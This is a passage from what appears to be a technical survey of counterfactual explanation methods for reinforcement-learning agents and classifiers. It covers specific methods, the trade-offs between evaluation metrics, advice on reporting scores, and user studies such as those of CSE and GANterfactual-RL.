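- **Week 2, one change left.** If the gardener keeps to a little water, the plant wilts, and a lot of water in week 3 saves it with probability 0.5. Using the change now gives only $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$.
- **Week 2, two changes left.** A lot of water in both weeks gives $0.75 \times 0.875 + 0.25 \times 0.5 \approx 0.78$.
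- **Week 1.** A change gains nothing, because the plant was healthy afterwards anyway.

The best single change is therefore the last one. In a new season, with new random numbers, the same plan (a little, a little, a lot) would succeed 73% of the time. The 50% is lower because it accounts for the bad luck in weeks 2 and 3.

In tests on simulated tasks with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the changed sequences always had a better expected outcome than the observed ones. The search guarantees that they are no worse, since it can always repeat the observed actions. When chance played a large part, the number of different explanations for one trajectory rose quickly with the number of changes allowed, $k$, so Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend keeping $k$ small.

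Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied the records of 73 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was symptom severity on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, chosen from 11. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. They suggest that most therapists had chosen almost the best themes. But their model also limits the possible gains, because it makes jumps of more than one severity level unlikely and rules out any theme that no therapist had used at that severity.

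For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The explanations mostly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the symptoms began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible. The calculation could still be wrong if therapists chose themes for reasons that the severity score does not capture, because the effects of those reasons would be attributed to the themes.

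### What the data cannot settle

The 50% in the plant example assumes that the same $u$ applies to both amounts of water. If each amount had its own random number, the answer would be 60%. No record of watering can show which version is right, because both predict the same results for every plant that anyone waters, and nobody can see what a lot of water would have done in a week when the plant got a little.

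Out of 100 wilted plants, 80 stay wilted with a little water, and 60 would recover with a lot. At most 20 of those 60 would also recover with a little, so between 40 and 60 of them are among the 80. The chance that a lot of water would have saved a plant that stayed wilted is therefore between 50% and 75%. Some causal models within these limits would even make week 2 the best single week to change.

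Counterfactual stability fixes the answer at 50% when there are two possible next states. With three or more, stable models can give different answers. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate the lowest and highest probability of each transition across all the models that fit. They then look for the fewest changes that reach a required return even in the worst case. Their ranges also allow for errors in transition probabilities estimated from data.

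They tested policies by their worst-case return over 100 observed paths in each environment. In Frozen Lake, their policies averaged 34.6, while those based on the Gumbel-max model averaged −4.8. In an aircraft navigation task, the averages were −24.6 and −78.3. This test favours a method that plans for the worst case, and the Gumbel-max policies might do better if their causal model were correct. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions had to change.

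To get these ranges, Lally and colleagues assume stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual. Without these assumptions, the ranges tend to be very wide or to run from 0 to 1.

The number of changes needed also depends on what counts as a better outcome. In one grid example, the agent walked into a fire. When one action was changed, most counterfactual paths avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it.

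### Small changes to continuous actions

Counting changed actions works poorly for an insulin dose or an engine's throttle, where any dose or setting can change by a tiny amount. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, add up the relative changes instead:

$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_{t+i} - a'_{t+i}|}{|a_{t+i}| + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Many small changes can add as much to $D$ as a few large ones, so changing 20 doses by 5% each gives about the same distance as doubling one dose. Changes to near-zero actions also increase $D$ sharply. With $\delta = 0.01$, raising a dose from 1 unit to 1.1 adds about 0.1, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 10. A search that minimises $D$ will therefore tend to adjust doses the patient was already getting rather than add new ones.

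The stated problem is to find the closest sequence with a higher return than the observed one. Dong and colleagues solve an easier version, in which they train a new policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,G(\tau') - \lambda\, D\,\bigr]$$

where $G(\tau')$ is the return of the new trajectory and $\lambda$ sets the price of changing the actions. They use TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtract the distance from the reward at the last step. This version does not stop at the smallest improvement. The policy keeps moving away from the observed actions as long as the extra return is worth more than the extra distance.

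The tests used a simulator of type 1 diabetes and Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a rocket. Each observed trajectory had 20 steps, which covered one hour in the diabetes simulator. In one example, slightly different insulin doses raised the return from 12.8 to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. The method can also require the actions to follow a fixed rule in certain states, such as injecting 0.03 units of insulin whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

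For each test trajectory, Dong and colleagues ran the new policy ten times from the same starting state and counted a success if any run beat the observed return. In Lunar Lander, the method succeeded for 81% of trajectories under one gravity setting and 82% across three. Rerunning the original policy succeeded for 61% and 50% respectively, so the test is lenient. A plan with a 10% chance of beating the observed return in each run has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten. The runs also draw new random events, so a success doesn't show that the new actions would have helped in the original episode.

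Their second metric compares the two policies by gain per unit of distance. The new policy wins if

$$\frac{G(\tau_p) - G(\tau)}{D_p} > \frac{G(\tau_b) - G(\tau)}{D_b}$$

where $p$ marks the new policy's best trajectory and $b$ the original policy's. (The paper compares ratios of gains and distances, which amounts to the same thing.) In the diabetes task, the new policy won in 67% of cases for a single patient and 86% for several patients. In Lunar Lander, it won in only 38% of cases under one gravity setting but 94% across three. With one setting, then, it found improvements more often than the original policy but usually paid more for them in changed actions. The test sets were small, with 18 trajectories for diabetes and 12 for Lunar Lander.

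A fixed rule can make improvement much harder. When the lander had to switch off its engines whenever it was barely drifting sideways, the success rate under one gravity setting fell to 31%, well below the baseline.

### Several ways to avoid a failure

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for changes to the last $k$ actions before a failure, such as a crash, that would have prevented it. A changed sequence is valid only if it avoids the failure when the simulator replays the random events of the original episode. Among the valid sequences, NSGA-II, which RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind also use, optimizes four objectives: small changes, few changes, recent changes and a high probability of avoiding the failure under other random events. Gajcin and Dusparic call this probability "stochastic uncertainty", although higher values are better.

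For discrete actions, two of the goals are the same, because the size of the change is defined as the share of actions that changed. Recency adds a preference for late changes. The printed formula gives every position the same weight, but the results fit a version that weights each change by how many steps before the failure it occurs:

$$\text{Recency} = \frac{2}{k(k+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} i \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}]$$

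Here $n$ is the step at which the failure occurs and $a^*$ are the changed actions. Lower scores are better. With $k = 5$, changing only the last action scores 0.07 and changing only the first scores 0.33. The printed version would give 0.07 to any change to a single action, but methods that changed exactly one action averaged between 0.09 and 0.31.

A search that favors few and recent changes leads to one decisive late action, such as an emergency stop. That action may prevent a crash without revealing the earlier mistake, such as driving too close to the car in front. Testing the changed sequence under other random events helps, because a last-moment rescue is more likely to depend on luck.

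Gajcin and Dusparic compared ACTER with methods that pick one important action and try random replacements for it. The table shows the most successful of these methods in each task, based on 247 motorway crashes and 62 dead tomato plants.

| Task | Method | Failures with a valid sequence | Actions changed | Chance of avoiding failure under other random events | Sequences per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
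| Motorway | ACTER | 89% | 30% of 5 | 0.85 | 2.36 |
| Motorway | Least certain action | 53% | 20% of 5 | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| Farm | ACTER | 100% | 42% of 10 | 0.00 | 2.04 |
| Farm | Action with most at stake | 92% | 10% of 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On the motorway, ACTER found more solutions, and they were more reliable. The farm results are less convincing. Changing a single action saved 92% of the plants, often by harvesting earlier, while ACTER changed about four actions on average. Some of its changes were probably unnecessary, and any that came after an early harvest could hardly have mattered. The zeros in the farm rows would mean that none of the sequences would have worked in different weather, which is odd because an earlier harvest should save the plant in many kinds of weather.

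Several different sequences let users choose, for example, between slowing down and changing lanes. Gajcin and Dusparic propose three diversity metrics: the average number of sequences per failure (which they call coverage), how much the sequences differ in their actions, and how much they differ in their scores on the other metrics. For difference in actions, the formula is

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{|X_f|} \sum_{x \in X_f} \; \sum_{A_i \neq A_j} \text{Dist}(A_i, A_j)$$

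where $X_f$ is the set of failures and the inner sum runs over pairs of sequences for the same failure. On the motorway, ACTER scored 0.37 and the best alternative 0.15. For difference in scores, the figures were 0.19 and 0.13.

As printed, both formulas add up the differences between pairs of sequences without dividing by the number of pairs, so returning more sequences raises the result even if they are no more varied. A generator that optimised difference in actions could vary actions that have no effect on the outcome. Optimising difference in scores could favour returning a poor sequence alongside a good one. ACTER limits this by discarding any sequence that another one matches or beats on every goal.

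### Explaining a learned reward function

Pairs of trajectories can also help explain the reward function an agent was trained on. Developers sometimes have a program learn this function from people's demonstrations or preferences, and the result may not match what those people value. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show a user two short trajectories from the same starting state, each with its average reward. If a car's average reward is 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user can guess that the function penalises swerving.

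They score each pair on six criteria:

| Criterion | What a high score requires |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar states and actions |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier pairs |
| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | A higher average reward for the changed trajectory than for the original |
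| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

Realisticness is a proxy for plausibility, based on the assumption that an agent trained on the reward function would tend to produce high-reward trajectories. It therefore gives lower scores to examples of bad behaviour, even though a user may need to see what the function punishes. The printed formula for state importance is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when the agent has no preference among actions, so maximising it would select the opposite of what the paper describes.

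Wehner and colleagues rescaled each criterion to between 0 and 1 and combined the six in a weighted sum. To find good weights, they drew 30 random sets and used each to generate 1,000 pairs. The reward function came from a grid game in which the agent rescues people from a burning building. The researchers tested neural networks in place of human users, training them on 800 of the 1,000 pairs from each set of weights and then having them predict the rewards of unseen trajectories.

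The networks' predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards. Of the six weights, validity's was most strongly associated with good predictions, possibly because large differences in reward give a network more to learn from. The weights for realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance had moderate associations, and sparsity's had almost none or a negative one. Yet the best set of weights gave sparsity 0.85, below only validity and proximity at 0.98 each. With only 30 sets of weights, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the order of the weaker criteria is uncertain. The order also changed with a different method of generating the pairs.

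A criterion's influence depends on how much its scores vary between candidate pairs, as well as on its weight. If all the pairs score about the same on a criterion, even a large weight hardly affects which pair ranks first. In a test with random weights, validity and state importance had the most influence on the total because their scores fell steeply from the best candidates to the rest.

Sparsity was of little value for the networks, but it may be more useful to people, who can compare only a few things at once. However, short trajectories show less of the behaviour that takes several steps, and Wehner and colleagues chose trajectories over single states partly to let users see such behaviour. The trajectories from their best generator averaged fewer than three steps.

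## How the metrics trade off against each other

Wehner and colleagues needed weights to combine their six criteria for trajectories. Combining the metrics for edited states also requires weights, because a candidate that does well on one metric often does badly on another. The table shows scores for the four candidates from the grid. The visits and path probabilities are invented, but the other columns follow from the rules of the game.

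| Candidate | Features changed | L1 | Actions needed | Visits in 10,000 recorded states | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: removes the wall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.001 |
| B: moves the agent past the wall | 1 | 3 | 5 | 150 | 0.525 |
| C: moves the dragon | 2 | 6 | unreachable | 400 | – |
| D: changes the wall's code to 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 | unreachable | 0 | – |

The path probabilities assume an agent that samples its actions and usually goes around the wall. It takes each of the five steps to B with probability of about 0.88, and each of the three steps to A (RIGHT, CHOP, LEFT) with probability 0.1. C's 400 visits come from other games, which started with the dragon at (1,5).

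Candidate D is best by L1 distance, A by path length, B by path fidelity, and C by number of visits. A, B and D tie on sparsity.

Two of these winners, C and D, are poor answers to the observer's question. D is the kind of adversarial example that a search for the smallest distance tends to find. *CounterFlow* (2026) notes the same problem for image classifiers. C is a real state, but its number of visits does not depend on the query, so a generator that maximised visits alone would return the same state for every query with SHOOT as the target action, much like the stock scenes that score well on validity.

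Only some pairs of metrics conflict. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) point out in *counterfactuals*, their paper on a software package for explaining classifiers, that an edit that changes few features also tends to be small overall. But a very small edit tends to leave the model's output nearly the same, so proximity conflicts with validity.

### Adding the scores together

The simplest way to combine metrics is a weighted sum, as in RACCER's loss. For a path of $n$ actions with probability $p$, and a risk $r$ that the agent doesn't shoot at the end of it, the sum could be

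$$L = w\,\frac{n}{20} + (1 - p) + r$$

where $w$ is the weight on length and the other two weights are 1. Suppose the risk is 0.3 for A and 0.05 for B, which are again invented numbers.

| Weight on length | Loss for A | Loss for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 + 0.999 + 0.3 = 1.449 | 0.25 + 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.775 | B |
| 10 | 1.5 + 0.999 + 0.3 = 2.799 | 2.5 + 0.475 + 0.05 = 3.025 | A |

The selected state changes at a weight of about 7.7. A weight on either side of that could be reasonable, since an operator in a hurry may care much more about length than someone studying the agent's habits. But a user who sees only the selected state can't tell that a different weight would have produced a different explanation.

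Dividing the length by 20 also weights it. If the search allowed at most five actions and divided by 5, the length term would be four times as large, and the winner would change at a weight of 1.9. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) notes that competing objectives are hard to balance and that objectives on different scales need carefully chosen weights.

A weighted sum can also make some candidates impossible to choose. Suppose the score is the number of visits times a weight, minus the L1 distance. D then wins for every weight below 0.014 and C for every weight above it, so no weight selects A or B. B never wins because its 150 visits are fewer than the 186 that a point at the same L1 distance would have on a straight line between D and C. If the score uses $\log(1 + \text{visits})$ instead, B, which is a sensible compromise, wins for every weight between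 about 0.52 and 3.1.

Multiplying the scores prevents a good score on one metric from making up for a complete failure on another. *CounterFlowNet* (2026), a method for classifiers, uses the product

$$R = R_v^{\lambda_v} \cdot R_d^{\lambda_d} \cdot R_p^{\lambda_p} \cdot R_s^{\lambda_s}$$

where the four factors score validity, distance, plausibility and sparsity. If any factor is zero, so is the total, provided its exponent is above zero. The exponents lie between 0 and 1 and act as weights, and setting one to 0 switches that factor off. Someone still has to choose them, because the logarithm of the product is an ordinary weighted sum of logarithms.

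The scorecard paper describes a third option, ranking the metrics by importance. The search optimises the most important metric first, then optimises the next one while letting the first get worse by no more than a fixed amount. For example, if L1 distance comes first and path fidelity second, the search selects A when L1 distance may rise from 0.4 to 2, and B when it may rise to 3. These allowances replace the weights and have the advantage of being in each metric's own units, but the computer has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each metric.

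### Filters and thresholds

A hard filter discards every candidate that fails a test and ranks the rest by another metric. On the grid, a tester could require a minimum number of visits and then choose the remaining candidate with the smallest L1 distance.

| Minimum number of visits | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | D |
| 1 or 2 | A |
| 3 to 150 | B |
| 151 to 400 | C |

With the right threshold, any of the four can be selected, including the two that the weighted sum of distance and raw visits never selected. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) calls the general version of this approach the ε-constraint method, which optimises one objective and turns all the others into constraints.

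Filters suit yes/no requirements, such as whether the agent takes the target action or whether a cell code exists in the game, but are less suitable for properties that vary by degree. *ACE* (2025), another method for classifiers, gives a counterfactual an infinite penalty if its local outlier factor is above a threshold, typically 1.5, and no penalty otherwise. With that threshold, a state with a factor of 1.49 counts as fully plausible, while one with 1.51 is rejected even if it is very close to the query.

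A filter may also remove the most useful explanation. Requiring at least three visits eliminates A, even though removing the wall most directly explains why the agent did not shoot. If no candidate passes the filter, the user gets no explanation, which lowers coverage but does not affect the average scores of the states that pass.

### Pareto fronts

RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind use the third approach, which postpones the choice. They return the Pareto front, which contains every state that no other state dominates. One state dominates another if it is better on at least one metric and no worse on any other.

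With only L1 distance and path length, the front on the grid contains A and D. Adding path fidelity brings in B, and adding visits brings in C, so the front contains all four candidates. Each new metric gives candidates another way to avoid being dominated, so a front based on many metrics may exclude very little. Extreme candidates such as D also stay on the front, in D's case because no candidate has a smaller L1 distance. A tester therefore still needs a filter to remove impossible states.

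MOC (Dandl, Molnar, Binder and Bischl, 2020) uses this approach for classifiers. Its four objectives are the gap between the model's output and the desired output, the distance from the original, the number of changed features and the distance to the nearest training examples. Dandl and colleagues describe MOC as using a version of NSGA-II, the algorithm behind the two RACCER variants. It also resets some features at random to their original values, which keeps the edits sparse, and prefers candidates that differ from the rest in their features as well as their scores. The user can weigh the metrics after seeing the returned candidates. This set only approximates the true Pareto front, because an evolutionary search isn't guaranteed to find it.

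Someone still has to choose one counterfactual from the Pareto front. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) collects counterfactuals from several explanation methods and removes those that are invalid, not actionable or dominated, which shrinks the set by 88% on average. It then selects one compromise from the remainder. Any such selection has to compare a gain on one metric with a loss on another, which implicitly weights the metrics.

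Researchers often use the hypervolume to compare whole fronts. With two metrics, this is the area between the front and a point set at the worst values. If the metrics are L1 distance and visits, with worst values of 6 and 0, the four grid candidates cover an area of 452, and B alone covers 450 of it. C and D add nothing because each has the worst value on one of the two metrics. The hypervolume therefore favors compromises, but it doesn't show which compromises a method offers.

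A Pareto comparison ignores any property that is not among its metrics. *P²CE* (2026) compares its method with MAPOCAM, which is guaranteed to find Pareto-optimal solutions, on average distance, maximum distance and number of changes. MAPOCAM had the higher hypervolume but was more prone to producing outliers, which none of the three metrics measures. It also took 100 seconds on one dataset, where the paper's own method took less than one.

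### What SAFE-RL's extra losses cost

For agents, Samadi and colleagues measured trade-offs directly by switching SAFE-RL's two saliency losses, the salient-pixel penalty and the saliency prediction, on and off in the motorway task. The table adds the other four scores to the validity results given earlier. Lower is better in every column except validity.

| Losses used | Validity | Pixels changed | Average change | LPIPS | FID |
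|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 78% | 2.274 | 0.113 | 1.392 |
| Saliency prediction | 95% | 77% | 2.061 | 0.115 | 1.504 |
| Salient-pixel penalty | 81% | 55% | 1.460 | 0.038 | 1.145 |
| Both | 100% | 58% | 1.559 | 0.049 | 1.282 |

The salient-pixel penalty cut the share of changed pixels from 78% to 55% and the average change by over a third. Validity rose slightly even though the generator had less freedom, so many of the edits that the penalty removed probably had little influence on the agent.

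The saliency prediction raised validity much more than the penalty did, but it left the number of changed pixels almost the same, and FID worsened from 1.392 to 1.504. The results are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, so a difference of this size could be chance. However, FID also rose from 1.145 to 1.282 when the prediction was added to the penalty, which makes chance less likely.

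The version with both losses beats the first two rows in every column, so those rows are not on the Pareto front. Most of the improvement over the basic generator therefore involved no trade-off. The remaining choice is between the last two rows, one of which has 19 percentage points higher validity but slightly larger edits and a slightly worse FID.

Even this trade-off is uncertain, because the distance scores, as defined, do not exclude invalid states. About a fifth of the edits in the third row failed to produce the target action. If these edits were smaller than the successful ones, they made that row's average distances look better.

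### Proximity against density in supervised learning

The best measurements of the trade-off between proximity and density come from supervised learning, mostly from classifiers of tabular data. The trade-off may differ in size for reinforcement-learning agents, whose states are linked in time.

The closest counterfactual may lie where real examples are scarce, as noted earlier for images. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) adds that this depends on how close the original is to a change in output and how many examples of the desired category are nearby. The trade-off can therefore be severe for some queries and absent for others.

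Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the cost by varying one weight. Their method searches for an edit $\delta$ to the original $x_0$ that minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \alpha\,\bigl[\tau - \log p(x_0 + \delta \mid c)\bigr]^{+}$$

The second term penalizes densities below the threshold $\tau$ and is zero above it. The density comes from a flow that also takes into account $c$, the average probability that 40 similar classifiers assign to the target class. The search can adjust $c$ but must keep it above a chosen minimum. The next table shows results for HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, with that minimum set to 0.70.

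| Density weight $\alpha$ | L1 distance from the original | Distance to the nearest real examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 2.19 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.401 |
| 20 | 2.53 | 0.399 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 20 increased the L1 distance from the original by 56% and reduced the distance to real examples by 11%. These percentages are not directly comparable because the two distances are measured differently, but the returns clearly diminished. Going from 10 to 20 added 0.13 to the L1 distance and brought the counterfactuals only 0.002 closer to real data. On a diabetes dataset, raising the weight from 1 to 20 increased the L1 distance from 0.52 to 0.80 but reduced the distance to real examples only from 0.243 to 0.237.

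Making counterfactuals more robust to retraining can worsen both proximity and plausibility. When Kostrzewa and colleagues raised the minimum agreement from 0.70 to 0.90 on HELOC, with $\alpha$ at 5, the counterfactuals stayed valid for 98% of classifiers retrained on other data, up from 93%. But the L1 distance grew from 2.19 to 3.24 and the distance to real examples grew from 0.409 to 0.500, so larger edits do not always bring counterfactuals closer to the data.

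*NICE* (2021) tests the trade-off on 40 datasets by running one search with different goals. The search finds the most similar training example that the classifier correctly assigns to the other category. It then copies features from that example into the original, one at a time, until the output changes. At each step it chooses the feature with the best reward, which favours few changes, a small distance or a low autoencoder error, depending on the version. A fourth version skips the copying and returns the training example itself.

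The table gives each version's average rank among ten methods for a neural-network classifier, where 1 is best. The last column is the share of counterfactuals that also changed the output of a second classifier trained on the same data.

| Goal | Features changed | Distance | Distance to five nearest real examples | Valid for second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few changes | 1.42 | 1.86 | 3.86 | 68% |
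| Small distance | 1.67 | 1.72 | 3.92 | 69% |
| Low autoencoder error | 3.33 | 3.48 | 2.76 | 81% |
| None (training example) | 5.17 | 5.10 | 1.92 | 94% |

Aiming for few changes or for a small distance gave almost the same result, but both ranked worse on plausibility, and nearly a third of their counterfactuals failed on the second classifier. The training example is real and usually works for both classifiers, but it changes the most.

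L1 and L2 distance produced similar rankings in these tests, with correlations above 0.9. In the grid, however, a change of units reversed the order of the candidates. The results probably differ because all the distances in *NICE* first put the features on comparable scales. The plausibility scores agreed less with one another, so conclusions about plausibility depend more on the chosen measure.

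Dandl and colleagues found a similar pattern on six datasets with five models each. WhatIf, which returns the most similar recorded examples with the desired output, made the largest changes but stayed close to the data by design. NICE made larger changes than MOC on average, but its counterfactuals were closer to the data. MOC had the highest hypervolume, closely followed by NICE. The hypervolume comparison favours MOC somewhat, because MOC optimises the same scores and stops searching when the hypervolume no longer improves.

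In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, no method was best on every metric. CADEX produced the counterfactuals closest to the originals, though sometimes in low-density regions, while DiCE changed the fewest features. SACE's counterfactuals were nearest to the data but furthest from the originals. PPCEF was an exception, ranking second for closeness with one of the highest densities. As noted earlier, PPCEF has an advantage on the density score, but it has none on closeness. So even when two metrics conflict, a better search can sometimes improve both.

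The choice of distance matters more for time series. Li and colleagues' method made larger total changes than methods that edit the series directly, but its largest change at any single time step was about the same as for two of those methods. The decoder spreads an edit over the whole series, so small changes add up to a large total. A generator that redraws a whole game frame could similarly make many faint changes and no large one.

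### Reporting the scores

Because these metrics conflict, it is easy to make a method look good by leaving out one score. A few reporting rules would prevent the most common problems.

Validity should be reported with coverage, because a method that discards its invalid states, as RACCER does, always has a validity of 100%. Multiplying validity by coverage gives the share of all queries that get a valid answer. In the neural-network tests in *NICE*, five competing methods found valid counterfactuals for only 49 to 78% of examples, while all versions of NICE reached 100% because they can always fall back on a training example. A method for explaining agents may have no such fallback, since recordings of an agent contain no example of an action it never takes. Papers on agents should therefore also report how many queries could have an answer at all.

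Distances should be averaged only over valid states, and only over queries that all the compared methods answered. Suppose 60 queries are easy and 40 are hard. Method X answers all of them, with an average distance of 1 on the easy ones and 5 on the hard ones. Method Y answers only the easy ones, with an average distance of 1.5. X is closer on the queries that both answered, but its overall average is 2.6, compared with 1.5 for Y, because it includes the hard queries.

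When Li and colleagues tested their method without experience replay, which reuses earlier attempts during training, they computed distance and plausibility only on valid counterfactuals. Median validity was slightly higher without replay, but the valid counterfactuals looked much less like real data. Including failed attempts in the average could have partly hidden this difference.

Restricting the comparison to shared queries is difficult with many methods. If five methods each answer 80% of queries and fail independently, all five answer only about 33% of the queries. Comparing two methods at a time keeps more of the data. *NICE* instead ranks the methods on every query and gives the worst rank to any method without an answer.

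Plausibility should be measured with a different model from the one that guided the search. With a random-forest classifier, the version of NICE that minimised autoencoder error had an average rank of 2.88 on that error, about the same as the 2.91 for real training examples (lower is better). It ranked clearly worse than the real examples on four other measures of plausibility, including distance to the five nearest real examples, where the ranks were 2.54 and 1.77. Measuring only autoencoder error would have made its counterfactuals seem as plausible as real data.

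Kostrzewa and colleagues avoided this problem. They used a flow to guide their search, but they measured plausibility by the distance to real examples and tested robustness on 60 retrained classifiers that were not used to build the method. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) similarly uses an oracle score that requires two independently trained classifiers to agree on the wanted category. For an agent, a tester could train a second density model on recordings of different players.

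Trivial baselines show how much of a score a method could get without explaining anything. They cost almost nothing to run.

| Baseline | What it scores well on | What it scores badly on |
|---|---|---|
| The query, unchanged | Proximity and sparsity | Validity |
| One recorded state per target action, for every query | Validity and plausibility | Proximity |
| The nearest recorded state with the target action | Validity and plausibility | Often proximity and sparsity |
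| A random state from the simulator | Rule-based plausibility | Validity and proximity |

The recorded states are fully valid only if the agent always takes the same action for the same input and the tester saved the complete input, including earlier frames. The nearest recorded state is the hardest baseline to beat. Even if a generator makes smaller edits than this baseline, its states must still be shown to be valid and plausible, because the baseline has both properties automatically.

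Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, partly because methods pursue different goals. Of the 14 methods for classifiers that Gajcin and Dusparic compared, seven address sparsity and seven address closeness to the data, but only three address both. Comparison would be easier if papers reported every metric for each query, along with its scale, whether higher or lower is better, and any weights or thresholds. Readers could then apply their own weights and check whether the same method still comes first.

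## Whether better scores help people understand the agent

Researchers could weight the metrics more easily if they knew which ones matter to the people who use the explanations. In 2021, Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that only 21% had been tested with users, and only 7% had been compared with another method in a user study. Such comparisons are more common among the few methods for agents. The papers introducing CSE, GANterfactual-RL and RACCER each report a user study that compares the method with an alternative.

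### Finding out what is wrong with an agent

Olson and colleagues first tested whether CSE's frames look real. Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The average rating was 4.97 for ten frames from the game, 4.00 for ten from CSE, and 1.93 for ten from a stripped-down version of CSE. They found no significant difference between CSE and the game (p = 0.458, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two were actually equal). This doesn't show that the frames looked equally real, though. CSE's average was 0.97 below the game's, which is about a third of the gap between the stripped-down version and the game.

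Another 60 people tried to identify a faulty agent. Olson and colleagues had trained one of two agents with its own ship masked out of the picture. Both agents scored about the same, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. Each participant watched each agent play a full game, said which one was faulty, and chose which of four objects the faulty agent could not see. They then studied ten explanations for each agent, noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, looked at a chart of their notes, and answered the same questions again.

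Half of the participants saw CSE frames, and the other half saw real frames. Each real frame was the nearest of 25 million recorded frames in which the agent took a different action. Both groups also saw the differences from the query highlighted.

| Explanation | Right agent, before → after | "Can't tell", before → after | Exact fault, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE frames | 57% → 90% | 10% → 3% | 0% → 60% |
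| Nearest real frames | 63% → 47% | 7% → 23% | 0% → 17% |

The paper gives conflicting results for the real frames. One passage reports that they significantly improved the answers (p = 0.0009), but the table of answers shows a fall from 19 correct participants to 14, and a later passage gives p = 0.1432 for that fall. The fall is probably correct, since the discussion also describes it, but it could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence for the difference between the groups afterwards. A chi-square test on 27 correct answers out of 30 against 14 out of 30 gives p < 0.001.

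Real frames therefore helped less than imperfect ones that stayed close to the query. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reports that a 2022 study by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer also found a difference between what people find plausible and what fits the data. According to that study's title, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones in an abstract setting.

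However, the real frames had a particular disadvantage in Olson and colleagues' task, because the search for the nearest frame used the agent's own latent space. The faulty agent could not see its ship, so its latent vector contained no direct information about the ship's position, and the search did little to keep the ship in place. In one of the paper's examples, the ship moves, "which obscures the true flaw", whereas it never moved in the CSE frames for this agent. A search that compared the positions of all the objects might have produced much more helpful real frames.

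The two sets of frames differed in other ways. Some real frames came from a restarted game or had many more enemies than the query, which filled the picture with highlights. CSE aimed for the action that required the largest move in latent space, while the other search accepted whichever different action was nearest. The recordings also included random exploratory moves. The paper doesn't mention discarding these, so some real frames may have shown an action the agent would not choose.

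CSE's success in this task doesn't show that its frames were valid. When Huber and colleagues later tested CSE on the same two agents, the agents took the target action in only 17 to 18% of its frames. Participants could still identify the fault by noticing that the ship never moved. The faulty agent's choices did not depend on its ship's position, so changing the action probabilities that guide CSE's generator probably left the ship in place whether or not the new frame changed the agent's action.

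Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, set a similar task. A simulated robot failed to make coffee properly because an object was missing, moved or blocked. All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of how the scene should have looked for the agent to take the right action. Participants had to identify which object caused the failure and what had happened to it, choosing from 16 combinations. The generated images significantly improved participants' understanding, increased their satisfaction and trust, and reduced their mental effort.

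The generator in this study learns from the agent's experience in reverse order and predicts which scene would have come before the right action, rather than looking for the smallest edit. The agent had never encountered a missing or moved object in training, so the generated image probably tended to show the kitchen as it was before the tampering. Comparing that image with the snapshot would then almost reveal the answer. As with the invisible ship, the explanations suited the fault that participants had to find.

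### Recognising strategies and predicting moves

Huber and colleagues set a harder task, with no defective agents. They trained three Ms Pacman agents with different rewards. One used the game's normal scoring, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five important states and the action the agent took in each. They then chose, from a list of six objects, up to two that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy.

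Participants scored a point for choosing the object that the agent's reward made most important. They could also choose Pacman, but they got no point if they chose any other object. A person who always chose Pacman and one other object at random would average 0.6 out of 3.

| Group | Participants | Validity on these agents | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | – | 0.80 |
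| CSE | 28 | 20–28% | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 46–59% | 1.65 |

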